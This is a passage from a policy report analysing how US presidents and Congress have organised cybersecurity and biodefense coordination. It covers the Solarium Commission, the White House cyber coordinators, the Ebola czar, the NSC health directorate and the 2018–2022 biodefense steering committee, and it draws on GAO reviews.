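The State Department's cyber bureau is one example. Congress wrote the bureau into law at the end of 2022, but its ambassador left the day Trump returned to office, and the administration had nominated no successor by the time of the report. The bureau had also lost some of its staff and money, and the secretary of state had proposed downgrading it. Because the law was still in place, Ma moved the recommendation from implemented to only partly implemented.

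The commission had wanted the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center strengthened and written into law. The Biden administration revived it within the office of the Director of National Intelligence, but in August 2025 then-director Tulsi Gabbard announced that it would close under a plan that also cut the office's staff by 40 percent. Its closure ended monthly classified briefings for companies that run critical infrastructure. CISA stayed open with fewer resources. The White House proposed cutting its budget by nearly 17 percent and its workforce by about a third, although a House committee supported a budget cut of only 5 percent.

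The post of National Cyber Director has lasted, and the Senate confirmed its third holder, Sean Cairncross, in August 2025. He is now leaving after clashes with other officials over AI security (Geller, 2026, *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*). The commission's successors think the job is unfinished, and their first request in 2025 was to give the office more authority, because it still can't enforce decisions across the government.

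The people who wrote the recommendations also grade them, so these tallies need to be read with care. The graders count a recommendation as "implemented" when Congress passes a law, the president issues an order or someone takes other definitive action, whether or not the country becomes harder to hack. FDD's memo on the commission's success, published in the same month as the 2025 tally, puts the share of recommendations implemented at three-quarters. The tally puts it at 35 percent, or about 70 percent including those "nearing implementation". The memo's figure looks like the 2024 count with both categories included. The fall from 48 to 35 percent is probably real, since a group grading its own work has little reason to invent a decline.

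Jordan Tama, a foreign policy scholar, studied 51 national security commissions. He found that those that followed a crisis had about half their recommendations adopted on average, while those without a crisis had about 31 percent adopted in full. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies said in December 2020 that the Solarium Commission would exceed 31 percent within a year of reporting. That was true of the 52 recommendations that needed legislation, but the defense bill covered about 30 percent of all 82. In its first tally, in 2021, the commission counted 22 percent of the 82 as implemented.

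At its peak in 2024, the commission roughly matched the average for commissions that follow a crisis, a good result for a commission that did not follow one. By 2025 it was only slightly above the average for commissions formed without a crisis. The comparison is a little unfair to the commission, because Tama's figures measure adoption and may not subtract recommendations that a later government reversed.

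### Why the cyber director passed and the vice president did not

The SolarWinds intrusion came to light too late to explain why Congress created the cyber director. In that intrusion, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, attackers hid a back door in updates to network management software that many federal agencies used. CISA issued its emergency order to those agencies, *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise* (2020), on December 13. House and Senate negotiators had settled the text of the defense bill, including the cyber director, by December 3. The House took up the final version on December 8, the day the security company FireEye disclosed that hackers had stolen its tools, and the Senate passed it on December 11.

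Trump then vetoed the bill over other matters, so Congress had to vote again after SolarWinds was public. The bill gained no votes in the Senate, though the hack may have made some members more determined to pass it. LegiScan's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* records 84 senators in favor and 13 against on December 11, and 81 in favor and 13 against when the Senate overrode the veto on January 1.

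COVID-19 is a better explanation. FDD argued at the time that the government's poor planning for the virus had convinced Congress that the country needed a cyber director before a cyber crisis. That is plausible, but FDD employs former commission staff, and this was its interpretation of what members thought. COVID-19 also cannot be the whole explanation, because it affected both fields at once and was a biological disaster. If a recent disaster were enough, the vice president should have been put in charge of biodefense by the end of 2020.

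The two bodies differed more clearly in membership. The Atlantic Council's *About the Commission* describes the biodefense commission as a body of former high-level policymakers. It had no founding statute and relied on donations, which the Hudson Institute, a think tank, managed. Its members knew Washington well, but as former officials they could not add amendments to bills. Solarium's sitting members of Congress could, and its executive branch members gave departments a reason to negotiate early.

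A founding law was not enough, though. The Graham-Talent commission had one, and it too ended up giving Congress an F. Most of its members no longer held office. This suggests that having sitting legislators as members matters more than an official mandate, but the comparison covers only three commissions.

Drafted legislative text and a must-pass defense bill also helped, but their effects are hard to separate from those of the commission's membership. The drafts were useful because members could hand them to colleagues, and the defense bill was available because two commissioners sat on the committees that write it. In FDD's memo, Solarium staff credit all of these factors, along with the issue's lack of partisan history. They are well placed to know, although people who succeed tend to credit their own deliberate choices.

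Biodefense proposals also had a must-pass bill available at least once. The defense act for fiscal 2017 ordered four departments to write a biodefense strategy, as the panel had recommended a year earlier, but left out the panel's request to put the vice president in charge. This suggests that the request itself was the obstacle.

The two requests were very different. Creating a cyber director gives Congress some influence over the White House, because the Senate confirms the director and committees can call the director to testify. A vice president is already in office, doesn't need Senate confirmation, and by custom doesn't testify. Congress can assign a vice president duties but can't make a president listen to the vice president, so members had little to gain from doing so and risked losing a constitutional argument.

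Later events in biodefense support this reading. In December 2022, seven years after the panel's report and nearly three years after the pandemic began, Congress established a White House office for pandemics through a must-pass year-end spending law. Congress might not have created the office without COVID-19, but the office was of a familiar kind, with a director and a staff, and it left out the vice president.

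Solarium's failed recommendations offer a further test, because the membership, timing, drafting and annual bill were roughly the same as for those that succeeded. Congress created the cyber director the commission asked for, but it has refused to create a Bureau of Cyber Statistics, pass a national data privacy law or grant one request that concerned only Congress itself.

The right kind of request seems to have been necessary for success, and sitting members of Congress who could attach it to a bill sped up its adoption. An AI commission with the same advantages could reasonably expect to win a new office or a set of required reports, but should expect much less if it asks someone powerful to give something up.

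### The committees that kept their shares

Both commissions concluded that Congress is as divided as the agencies it oversees. The Solarium Commission recommended that each chamber create a select committee on cybersecurity to hold most of the jurisdiction that many committees now share. Congress has a precedent in the House and Senate intelligence committees, which it set up in the 1970s after revelations of abuses by the intelligence agencies.

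The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense took a gentler approach. It pressed Congress to coordinate its oversight, and in May 2024 it published *Proposed Congressional Hearings on the Recommendations of the 2024 National Blueprint*, an agenda for the existing committees. No chair has to give up any authority to follow it, but oversight remains divided among the committees.

Neither approach has reduced the number of committees. Ma writes that Congress has shown "no appetite" for consolidating cybersecurity in one committee in either chamber, and that existing committees' jurisdictions overlap and sometimes compete. The problem predates both commissions. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees, and it called for a single point of oversight in each chamber.

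Divided oversight takes up agencies' time, since each committee can demand testimony, briefings and reports, and the officials who prepare them are often the ones running the program. Less visibly, agencies can also get conflicting instructions. One committee may press an agency to share more information with companies while another worries about the privacy of the same data, and the agency has to satisfy both or choose between them. Fragmentation also hides gaps. A committee that oversees health can ask whether hospitals are ready for an outbreak, and one that oversees agriculture can ask about animal disease, but neither has a reason to ask who is responsible for a virus that moves from farms to hospitals.

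New powers are especially slow to arrive. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) opened its report with a short story by Peter Singer and August Cole, in which a cyberattack has caused a toxic railroad accident in Baltimore while a congressional aide in Washington is still trying to get a draft bill to "all the other committees that touch on cybersecurity". In reality, CISA, a civilian agency, got its power to hunt for intruders on civilian networks through a defense bill, because that bill was certain to pass. This route is available once a year, and only for provisions that the other committees are willing to let through.

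The commission's greatest strength, having sitting committee chairs as members, probably did not help with this request. Chairs can move a bill, but they would also lose jurisdiction if Congress merged its committees. They lose little by comparison from an executive branch reform. The proposed Senate committee on AI would need votes from senators in the same position.

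## Coordinators appointed by the president

A president can name a coordinator by order or memo, without asking any congressional committee, and the new official can start within days. Presidents therefore often try this before anything else.

### How the job works

In May 1998, Bill Clinton signed a classified directive creating a typical version of the job, the National Coordinator for Security, Infrastructure Protection and Counter-Terrorism. A companion directive, the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), usually called PDD-63, made the coordinator responsible for getting departments to protect critical infrastructure such as power, banking and telecommunications.

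The coordinator worked on the National Security Council (NSC) staff and reported to the president through the national security adviser. He chaired a group of officials from the departments involved, all of assistant secretary rank or higher. That group reported to the Deputies Committee, where the departments' second-ranking officials meet. Harder questions could go to the Principals Committee of Cabinet secretaries, and then to the president. The coordinator sat on both committees as a full member when they discussed infrastructure.

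Clinton wrote that the coordinator "will not direct Departments and Agencies". The coordinator could only advise on their budgets, and even the planning staff was on loan from the departments.

Departments cooperate with a coordinator mainly because they expect the president to support the coordinator in any dispute that reaches the White House. That expectation can disappear quickly, and the president can dismiss the coordinator or abolish the post without a vote in Congress.

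### Richard Clarke, 1998 to 2003

Clinton gave the job to Richard Clarke, who had worked in the White House since 1992 and already handled counterterrorism. PDD-63 gave every agency 180 days to write a plan for protecting its own systems and two years to carry it out, and set a 2003 deadline for securing the whole country's infrastructure.

One of the Clinton administration's main proposals was a network to detect intrusions across federal computer systems. It drew objections over privacy, cost and technical feasibility, and the administration had abandoned it by the end of its term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructures* (2014). The Department of Homeland Security later built a comparable system, called EINSTEIN, with its own staff and stronger privacy rules.

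George W. Bush kept Clarke but abolished all the NSC groups he had inherited and moved their work to 17 committees. After the September 11 attacks, he made Clarke Special Advisor to the President for Cyberspace Security and chair of a new board. *Critical Infrastructure Protection in the Information Age* (2001), the White House order that set up the board, gave it about two dozen members, including eight Cabinet secretaries or their stand-ins, and ten standing committees. The order left every agency's existing authority unchanged. Clarke could "propose" policies to "appropriate officials", and his board could make recommendations on budgets. He reported to both the national security adviser and the new homeland security adviser.

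Clarke resigned in early 2003. Datamation reported that some industry analysts said the office had produced discussion and recommendations with no means of enforcing them. His successor, Howard Schmidt, quit within months, and the White House announced no plans to replace either man, according to Route Fifty's *People on the Move* (2003). Bush abolished both the board and the special adviser's post.

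The case for this was reasonable. Schmidt pointed out in his resignation email, quoted in Internet News' *White House To Lose Top Cybersecurity Advisor*, that the new Department of Homeland Security had taken over many of the board's duties and that the national cyber strategy was finished. But a secretary of homeland security has no more power over the Pentagon or the Justice Department than Clarke had. In *Departures Cast Doubt on IT Security at DHS* (Carlson, 2003), industry experts said that network security had become a second-tier concern.

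### The gap and Obama's coordinator

The White House still had cyber staff after 2003, but none of them covered the whole subject. The Cipher Brief's *RIP Cyber Coordinator*, by a former member of that staff, describes a job title that switched between "Critical Infrastructure Protection" and "Cyber Infrastructure Protection" depending on the day's agenda. His office handled some cyber issues, another group handled parts of the response to attacks, and separate NSC units oversaw offensive operations and intelligence.

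Barack Obama ordered a cybersecurity review soon after taking office. The White House's *Cyberspace Policy Review* of May 2009 concluded that no single agency had a broad enough perspective or enough authority for the problem. Obama promised a coordinator with "regular access to me", according to Scientific American's *Federal cyber security revolving door continues as Hathaway departs*. He then took seven months to fill the post. Melissa Hathaway, who had helped write the review and was reportedly a contender for the job, resigned in the meantime, dismayed by the delay, according to IEEE Spectrum's *White House Cybersecurity Aide Quits*.

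The delay in appointing the coordinator slowed work on the review's other recommendations. In October 2010 GAO found that the government had fully carried out two of the 24, one of which was to make the appointment. Sixteen of the other 22 had no milestones or plans. Agency officials told GAO that progress was slow because the post had been vacant and they were still waiting for the coordinator to assign their roles.

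Obama eventually chose Schmidt as coordinator, returning him to much the same work he had left in 2003. Michael Daniel, from the budget office, succeeded him in 2012. Both had a single NSC directorate for offensive and defensive cyber policy, which Clarke's successors under Bush had lacked. A Cipher Brief writer who regretted the post's end thinks the directorate made them relatively strong coordinators. They also ran the Cyber Response Group, which brought agencies together during attacks.

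### Abolition in 2018

Donald Trump kept the post at first and appointed Rob Joyce of the NSA, who served for 14 months. John Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018 and on his second day pushed out Joyce's boss, the homeland security adviser Tom Bossert, according to CBS News' *White House cybersecurity coordinator position eliminated*. Joyce left on May 11, and the White House abolished his post four days later.

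The White House gave two reasons for eliminating the cyber coordinator post, both reported by UPI (2018). It said the change would "streamline authority" for the senior directors who lead most NSC teams, and that cybersecurity was already a "core function" of the staff. These reasons reflected a general view that a smaller NSC leaves Cabinet secretaries freer to run their departments. Critics saw a simpler motive in Bolton's long-rumored wish to have the coordinator report to him instead of the president, which Axios described in *White House eliminates cyber coordinator post* (2018).

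Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, objected that the coordinator was the only federal official responsible for a government-wide response to cyber threats. A Cipher Brief article added that a lean NSC works only when the Cabinet works smoothly, and predicted that whichever department had the most influence with the president, probably Defense, would now get its way.

Both objections are fair but may overstate what the country lost. Axios noted that the NSC could not agree on important parts of cyber strategy even while it had a coordinator. Still, Congress replaced the post with the National Cyber Director less than three years later, which is the strongest evidence that the post filled a need.

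### Biodefense: an office closed, then missed

Bush also set up a White House office for bioterrorism and pandemics, which Obama closed soon after taking office in 2009. The H1N1 flu pandemic began a few months later, and the White House hurriedly recalled many of the office's experts, according to Kaniewski (2015), in *What the Obama Administration Still Hasn't Learned From the Ebola Crisis*. Kaniewski had worked for Bush and was writing to criticize Obama, but his main complaint, that the White House never formally rebuilt the office, is consistent with what Obama's own officials later said about Ebola.

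The best evidence on that response comes from *Struggling with Scale* (Konyndyk 2019), which draws on interviews with 19 senior US and UN policymakers. Konyndyk ran the foreign disaster office at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) during the outbreak, so he was judging his colleagues' work and some of his own.

In July 2014, as Ebola cases accelerated in West Africa, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and USAID could not agree on who should lead the US response. The CDC wanted joint leadership, while USAID's disaster office wanted a single commander. The White House was also divided, because health security, homeland security and disaster response belonged to different National Security Council directorates with separate reporting chains. One directorate wanted to use a framework designed for chemical, biological and nuclear events, and another wanted to send a disaster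 team.

Gayle Smith, the NSC's senior director for development, ended the argument on a Saturday conference call by telling the agencies that the White House preferred a disaster team. She did not have the title of czar, but she knew the disaster system well from an earlier job at USAID, and the Pentagon and the embassies in the region supported her choice. The team deployed on August 5, but for another month it and the CDC's staff worked largely in parallel, without a common strategy.

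Funding also distorted the response. Congress let the Pentagon move $750 million to Ebola when the CDC and USAID were nearly out of funds, and the White House pressed the Pentagon to take on any job it could pay for. One was managing treatment units, which USAID turned out to be able to do faster and at half the cost, but shifting the work took weeks.

### Ron Klain, coordinator for one emergency

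On September 30 a hospital in Dallas diagnosed Ebola in a traveler from Liberia, and two of his nurses caught it. The White House had been resisting calls for an Ebola czar. In October Obama appointed Ron Klain, a lawyer who had been chief of staff to two vice presidents. Klain had no medical background, and *Saturday Night Live* made fun of the choice.

Konyndyk describes an operation that was going reasonably well abroad but badly at home. Klain found that some domestic capabilities listed in official records, dating from the anthrax scares of the Bush years, did not exist in practice. Decisions on screening travelers had been stuck between agencies for months.

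The NSC normally invited officials of equal rank from each agency to its meetings, whether or not they knew the subject. Klain instead held regular meetings of the people who made the operational decisions, so a Cabinet secretary might sit beside a bureau chief. Cabinet members, who had been discussing details such as how to staff treatment units in their own meetings, could then use those meetings for strategy.

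Within days of arriving, Klain also took Obama the question of whether to ban travel from the affected countries. Members of Congress from both parties wanted a ban, but the CDC and USAID feared it would stop aid workers from going. Obama asked for ways to monitor travelers instead. Klain got the CDC and the border agency, which rarely worked together, to produce a plan, and Obama approved it. Klain then finished the emergency budget request and argued for it in Congress, which provided $5.4 billion in December. The request matched each agency's money to its assigned role, which left agencies less room to fight over responsibilities.

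Interviewees credited his direct access to the president and the fact that he belonged to none of the agencies. Because he was not a disease expert, none of them feared he would second-guess their science. Kaniewski called him "ineffective" in the 2015 article but gave no details.

Cases in Liberia began falling in late September, before Klain was appointed and before most American-built treatment beds opened, so he cannot take credit for turning the outbreak itself around.

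### The NSC's own review

The White House began a formal review in February 2015, led by Christopher Kirchhoff of the NSC staff. It involved 26 departments and agencies and ended in 2016 with a report containing 21 findings and recommendations. In an essay that Majalla republished, Kirchhoff wrote that the response had exposed gaps in every federal agency responsible for health or security, including a shortage of yellow fever vaccine for staff deploying to West Africa and an out-of-date pandemic plan at the military's Africa Command. In the report he warned that planners should prepare for an epidemic "an order of magnitude or two more difficult".

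The contrast between the response before and after Klain's appointment comes mostly from Konyndyk's interviews. Kirchhoff's essay does not describe the appointment as a turning point. Klain and the national security adviser, Susan Rice, oversaw the review, so it was hardly an independent judgment of his post. According to Global & Disaster Medicine's *HHS Expert Ebola Panel*, an outside panel commissioned by HHS found that the department had not applied its existing pandemic plans or coordination mechanisms. A czar would not necessarily fix those problems.

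### The health security directorate and the 2018 merger

In 2016 the White House set up an NSC Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense to track biological threats and coordinate future responses. The outgoing team chose a career civil servant, Elizabeth Cameron, to run it so that it would outlast the change of president. It lasted about 16 months under the new president. In May 2018, in the same reorganization that ended the cyber post, Bolton's staff removed the directorate's head, Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer, and merged its work into a directorate that dealt mainly with weapons of mass destruction. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had confirmed a new Ebola outbreak the day before Ziemer left.

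The merger became a political issue when COVID-19 arrived in 2020, but critics had objected to it before the pandemic, which makes their case more credible. In *Health Security Downgraded at the White House* (June 2018), Morrison warned that it was unclear which senior official would lead the response to a dangerous outbreak and that fragmentation would get worse. He acknowledged that Ziemer's team was still in the White House and that the administration had asked for another $51 million for global health security.

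Tim Morrison, who led the merged directorate for its first year, defended the merger in *The Washington Post* in March 2020. He argued that the White House had combined three units with overlapping work and had kept its biodefense experts. He had a point about the directorate's output, since the national biodefense strategy, which was nine months late when the critics were writing, came out in September 2018.

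The merger probably did some harm. It removed the one senior director whose only subject was outbreaks, and Ebola had shown how much time the NSC could lose when several directorates shared the subject. Trump's decision to put Pence in charge of the coronavirus response suggests that the merged unit lacked the standing to lead it. But Obama had also bypassed his existing staff in 2014, so a surviving directorate might have been bypassed too. Kirchhoff, one of the merger's critics, also blames the loss of funding for hospitals and the national medical stockpile. No one can separate the merger's effect from that of those cuts, but the merger seems unlikely to explain much of the death toll.

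Joe Biden re-created the directorate by executive order on his first day in office in January 2021. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in January 2025 and let his national security adviser decide which health security units to create. Gerald Parker, who led the NSC's biosecurity work, resigned that July. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* urged Trump to restore White House capacity. The separate pandemic office that Congress created still exists in law.

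### Answers to the four questions

| | Cyber coordinator | Health security directorate | Ebola coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it settle who decides? | Rarely | No clear case | Yes, with Obama's backing |
| Did it measurably change what agencies did? | Little by 2010 | Little on record | Yes: traveler monitoring, and funding matched to roles |
| Did it work in an emergency? | Ran a response group, results unclear | Merged before COVID-19 | Partly, and late |
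| Did it survive a change of president? | Until 2003, then 2017 to 2018 | Twice cut back under Trump | Temporary by design |

Klain's success may have owed more to the circumstances than to the post. Obama had already told the Cabinet that the Ebola response had to succeed, Congress was ready to spend, and the midterm elections made delay politically risky. Clarke and Schmidt had none of these advantages in an ordinary year, when their main task was to persuade departments to spend money preparing for attacks that had not happened yet. A coordinator seems best suited to a problem the president already cares about, when agencies are waiting for someone to force a decision.

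A temporary post also does not need to last, but nobody keeps the preparations going after it ends. Klain had left by April 2015, and the White House did not set up a permanent unit until the fall of 2016. Clayton's Super Intelligence Force also has a deadline, but there has so far been no emergency to make departments cooperate, so its influence depends even more on how closely Trump follows its work.

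## National strategies run by a committee of departments

Another remedy leaves the work with the departments but gives them a common plan. The White House publishes a national strategy that sets goals and lists the tasks under each. The heads of the departments involved form a steering committee to follow progress, and one of them chairs it. A small staff, mostly on loan from their departments, gathers information and prepares decisions.

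The chair usually leads the department that does most of the work, so the committee has easy access to experts. But the chair can't overrule the other secretaries, which is why the biodefense panel wanted the vice president in charge. The committee has to work by agreement, and disputes it can't resolve go to the White House, as they would without a committee.

The federal government ran biodefense through a committee of departments from 2018 to 2022. GAO began auditing this arrangement within weeks of its creation, and COVID-19 reached the United States 16 months after the arrangement began.

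### From a directive to a strategy

In April 2004, George W. Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10, *Biodefense for the 21st Century*. It divided biodefense into four functions: threat awareness, prevention and protection, surveillance and detection, and response and recovery. GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020), an audit of the later strategy, treats these functions as the earlier biodefense doctrine.

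The directive organized the work but did not produce a single plan for it. Tom Bossert, Trump's homeland security adviser, said while announcing work on a new strategy that Bush and Obama had both issued directives but the country had never had a comprehensive biodefense strategy, according to Defense Daily's *White House Initiates Comprehensive Biodefense Strategy, Official Says*. Bossert was promoting his own project, but the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Congressional Hearing Handbook* (2024) similarly describes the earlier policies as "disparate and uncoordinated".

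The defense act for fiscal 2017 required the new strategy, a plan for carrying it out, and a GAO review of both.

The White House released the National Biodefense Strategy on September 18, 2018. It covered natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks in a single document, with five goals and more than 240 activities. The goals were to assess biological risks and to prevent, prepare for, respond to and recover from incidents.

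On the same day, Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-14, that assigned responsibility for carrying out the strategy. The health secretary chaired a Biodefense Steering Committee, whose other members were the secretaries of State, Defense, Agriculture, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, the attorney general, and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A Biodefense Coordination Team inside HHS, with staff from more than a dozen agencies, did the daily work. The national security adviser still led on policy, so responsibility was split between HHS and the White House from the start.

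### Counting what the government spends

The most ambitious part of NSPM-14 was an attempt to review all federal biodefense spending together. Each agency had to list its biodefense programs, projects and activities, with their budgets. The coordination team would compare the lists with the strategy's goals and look for gaps, shortfalls and redundancies. Senior officials would then write joint guidance, updated every year, for agencies to follow in their next budget requests. The committee had no money of its own, but this guidance might influence what departments requested.

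Biodefense spending was hard to count. Many agencies had no budget line for it because the same program can serve several purposes. A program that prepares for all kinds of disaster, for example, also helps in an outbreak, so officials had to estimate what percentage of it counted as biodefense. The coordination team wrote guidance on how to do this, but officials at two agencies told GAO that biodefense was inherently hard to separate from other work.

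Agencies also had practical problems. One gave the job to program managers who did not know the budget figures, and had to bring in people from the comptroller's office. Two had trouble with the budget office's software. A government shutdown used up some of the time, and one large agency treated the first year as practice. Officials spoke of "garbage in, garbage out" and worried that these figures would become the baseline for later years.

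The inventory also left out most of what state governments, hospitals and companies contribute, although they own many of the resources that an outbreak response needs. HHS argued that NSPM-14 did not direct the coordination team to analyze these contributions. GAO disagreed, noting that the strategy was addressed to the whole country.

Officials from five of the eight agencies said the coordination team needed staff on loan from member agencies to succeed, but some agencies could not provide anyone full time. HHS asked Congress for $5 million to run the process in fiscal 2020, but Congress did not provide it.

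### GAO's review of February 2020

GAO spent 16 months on its review. It compared the strategy and NSPM-14 with GAO's standards for national strategies, cooperation between agencies and risk management. GAO interviewed officials from all eight agencies on the committee, in two rounds, and staff from the budget office. It could not interview the biodefense experts on the National Security Council staff, who held some of the missing documents.

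GAO's review was more favorable than its reputation suggests. GAO called the strategy a promising start, and officials from all eight agencies thought the process for finding gaps was at least somewhat well designed, though all eight said it was too early to know whether it would work.

GAO's main finding was that nobody had settled how the committee would make decisions. Under NSPM-14, members were to seek consensus and send disagreements through the National Security Council's usual process. Neither that memorandum nor the one governing the council gave steps for reaching consensus or for raising a question about moving resources between agencies. When GAO asked for more detail, HHS officials referred it to the same documents.

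Roles were equally unclear. The coordination team was supposed to prepare measures, milestones and agreed responsibilities for the National Security Council staff to approve within 120 days of the strategy's release. The deadline was January 2019, but a year later the council's staff had still not approved them and the team's charter was not final. Officials from two agencies attributed a "lapse in momentum" to turnover among the council's staff.

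The committee's main weakness was its lack of control over money. Officials from four agencies said it had no authority to decide how members spent their budgets or ranked their programs, and officials from four expressed reluctance to move resources away from their core missions. Only one agency's officials thought the governing bodies were well placed to assign new responsibilities when they found a gap, and a committee that can't do this will mostly list gaps without getting them filled.

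GAO recommended that HHS plan for the cultural change involved, document its methods of analysis, secure long-term staff and funding, and write down who makes and enforces decisions. HHS accepted all four. State, Veterans Affairs and the EPA commented that the committee and its team had limited authority to direct anyone, which was a deeper problem.

### The test of COVID-19

GAO published the review on February 19, 2020, when the coronavirus was already in the country. The leadership of the response changed twice in about seven weeks. In late January, Trump set up a White House Coronavirus Task Force under Alex Azar, the health secretary, who also chaired the steering committee. On February 26, Trump put Vice President Pence in charge of the task force. In mid-March, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, took over coordinating operations from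 HHS.

On March 11, between the two changes, Currie and Denigan-Macauley (2020), in *National Biodefense Strategy*, repeated GAO's findings to a House committee.

The steering committee was designed to follow a strategy over several years, not to command a response, so it would be unfair to blame it for failing to do so. It had spent most of its short existence on the inventory. FEMA also had good reasons to take over operations, since moving supplies and running emergency operations are its regular work.

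The strategy's goals included preparing for and responding to an outbreak, and the steering committee was the obvious place to settle in advance who would lead a response that outgrew HHS. The coordination team had drafted responsibilities, but they were still awaiting approval the month the virus arrived. Even if approved, they might not have bound a president who wanted a different leader, but they would have given the departments a starting point.

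GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) reviews the earlier preparations. The main agencies had written plans for working together in a biological emergency, and between 2009 and 2019 they held 74 joint exercises on anthrax attacks, flu pandemics and similar events. But they did not routinely examine the results together, so they could miss recurring weaknesses. GAO made 16 recommendations.

A steering committee with no power over budgets could still review after-action reports, for example. It would need only a staff to collect the reports and a chair to ask about recurring failures. Doing this from 2009 might have changed more than spending a year estimating percentages.

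The same habit continued after the pandemic. Chris Currie, one of the two GAO directors who testified in March 2020, later told Federal News Network that nobody had done a comprehensive after-action review of COVID-19. He thought this was understandable because people were ready to move on.

### The White House takes over in 2022

The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) updated the 2018 strategy and, like it, covered natural, accidental and deliberate incidents. A memorandum Joe Biden signed that October, NSM-15, moved leadership of the strategy from HHS to the White House. This answered the objection that a secretary can't direct other secretaries, but it made the strategy depend on how many staff the White House kept working on biodefense.

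The change also shows how easily efforts to reform a committee can be wasted. According to GAO's record of its 2020 recommendations, the coordination team no longer existed under the new strategy, and nobody took over its responsibilities. HHS told GAO that it no longer had the authority to do what it had agreed to. GAO closed three of the four recommendations as "no longer valid".

HHS had carried out only the recommendation on decision-making. In August 2020 the coordination team finished a set of rules for choosing priorities, along with charters for each body. Every member could propose recommendations, the team would discuss them, and a weighted vote would rank them before the secretaries reviewed the result. By then the strategy was nearly two years old and the country was six months into the pandemic. The structure that the rules governed disappeared little more than two years later.

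### The strategy without its staff

*Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose participants said the 2022 strategy was still in force in March 2026. Trump's 2025 national security and defense strategies do not mention biological threats. The participants took this as a sign that the administration accepted the existing strategies, but it could equally mean that the subject had become less of a priority. The paper also reports that the White House's central coordinating function had stood down, and that carrying out plans had long "eluded" the government in this field.

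The staffing figures support the more pessimistic reading. By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security. Under Trump the team shrank so much that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity, according to former officials in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). Their replacements included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer on loan from the research organization Rand. A White House official did not address the staffing changes but told the paper that the administration's commitment to AI and biological safety was "clear and ongoing".

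The Atlantic Council was more sympathetic in September. It argued that Trump had sensibly moved pandemic work into the National Security Council, alongside the rest of biodefense, and that a reorganization does not by itself show neglect. But it found too few officials left to do the work. It asked Trump to put the national security adviser in charge and to revise the strategy, which was then almost four years old.

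Outside groups now supply some of the information on biodefense spending that NSPM-14 was supposed to produce. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that biodefense spending across departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in the first year of Trump's second term. It also complained that cuts and reorganizations had made the budget harder to follow.

Under the administration's July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research, the White House science office will convene agencies to monitor advances where AI and biology meet, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer noted a report of another initiative, involving the White House cyber office and a senior HHS official. These new efforts could help with a risk that no agency is currently responsible for, though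 monitoring a risk doesn't necessarily make a group responsible for reducing it.

### One strategy for outbreaks and weapons

Some critics think that even a well-run committee would have been following the wrong kind of plan. Nabi (2026), in *Biodefense Blind Spot*, argues that a single strategy for every biological threat confuses natural outbreaks with weapons. He accepts that a single strategy made sense when natural and weaponized pathogens were subject to similar evolutionary limits, but he thinks AI removes those limits because an attacker may be able to design an agent to escape defenses built for natural disease.

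He gives three examples. Health agencies look for new variants of known pathogens in samples from patients, whereas catching a weapon early may mean watching orders for synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment. Vaccines and drugs in the national stockpile may fail against a pathogen designed to resist them. And with a weapon, unlike a natural virus, the government has to find out who made it.

Nabi's best evidence concerns DNA orders. In a study published in October 2025, researchers used AI to produce 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, and some of the screening software that DNA suppliers use missed many of them. Updated software caught 97 percent. The study supports spending more on screening, but it is weaker support for Nabi's claim that spending on pandemics crowds out defense against weapons, since he does not show that the money would otherwise have gone to that defense.

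The case for integration is still strong. Participants at the Livermore workshop expected an attacker to use a biological agent covertly, so an attack might at first look like an ordinary outbreak. The same doctors would see the first patients, and the same laboratories would test the samples, before anyone knew the cause. Attacks and ordinary outbreaks also require much of the same research. In 2026 the Pentagon official responsible for biological defense and the director of the National Institutes of Health agreed to develop treatments, diagnostics and protective equipment together, according to *USANCA's Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense* (Mauroni, 2026).

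Two strategies would also leave open how to divide money between them. Some workshop participants objected that pooling funds would not remove this trade-off and could weaken defense against biological weapons. This is a real danger because outbreaks happen far more often than attacks, and preparing for them has more political support. A single strategy with separate budgets would meet most of the objection. Nabi's proposals would fit within such a strategy. They include a military research agency that tests biological design tools and a Homeland Security office that enforces DNA screening.

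### How the remedy performed

The committee could rank priorities by weighted vote, but a department that lost the vote kept control of its own budget, so the committee did not settle who had final authority. Moving the lead to the White House in 2022 gave the strategy a leader with more standing, but the public record contains no case in which that leader overruled a department.

The inventory was the clearest change in what agencies did. Officials from three agencies said it was the first time the government had identified its activities across the whole of biodefense. GAO did not record any money moving as a result. The joint guidance could first have shaped the fiscal 2022 budget, which was due in February 2021, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Clear Lines of Responsibility Would Facilitate Implementation of the National Biodefense Strategy*. Trump, who created the process, had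 left office by then, so it never had a full budget cycle under him.

Recent proposals focus on this weakness. In a February 2026 report, republished by The Republic of Agora (2026), a working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies called for a National Security Council office with "budget integration authority" over biopreparedness. Most of the Livermore participants who discussed a White House office also wanted it to have a say over funding.

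In the emergency, Trump bypassed the committee. Its chair led the response for about four weeks, as head of a separate task force.

The strategy survived two changes of president, which few remedies in this field have done. The committee lasted less than two years after the first change, and the White House team that replaced it shrank soon after the second. By late 2026, the strategy Congress had required was most of what remained.

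## White House offices created by law

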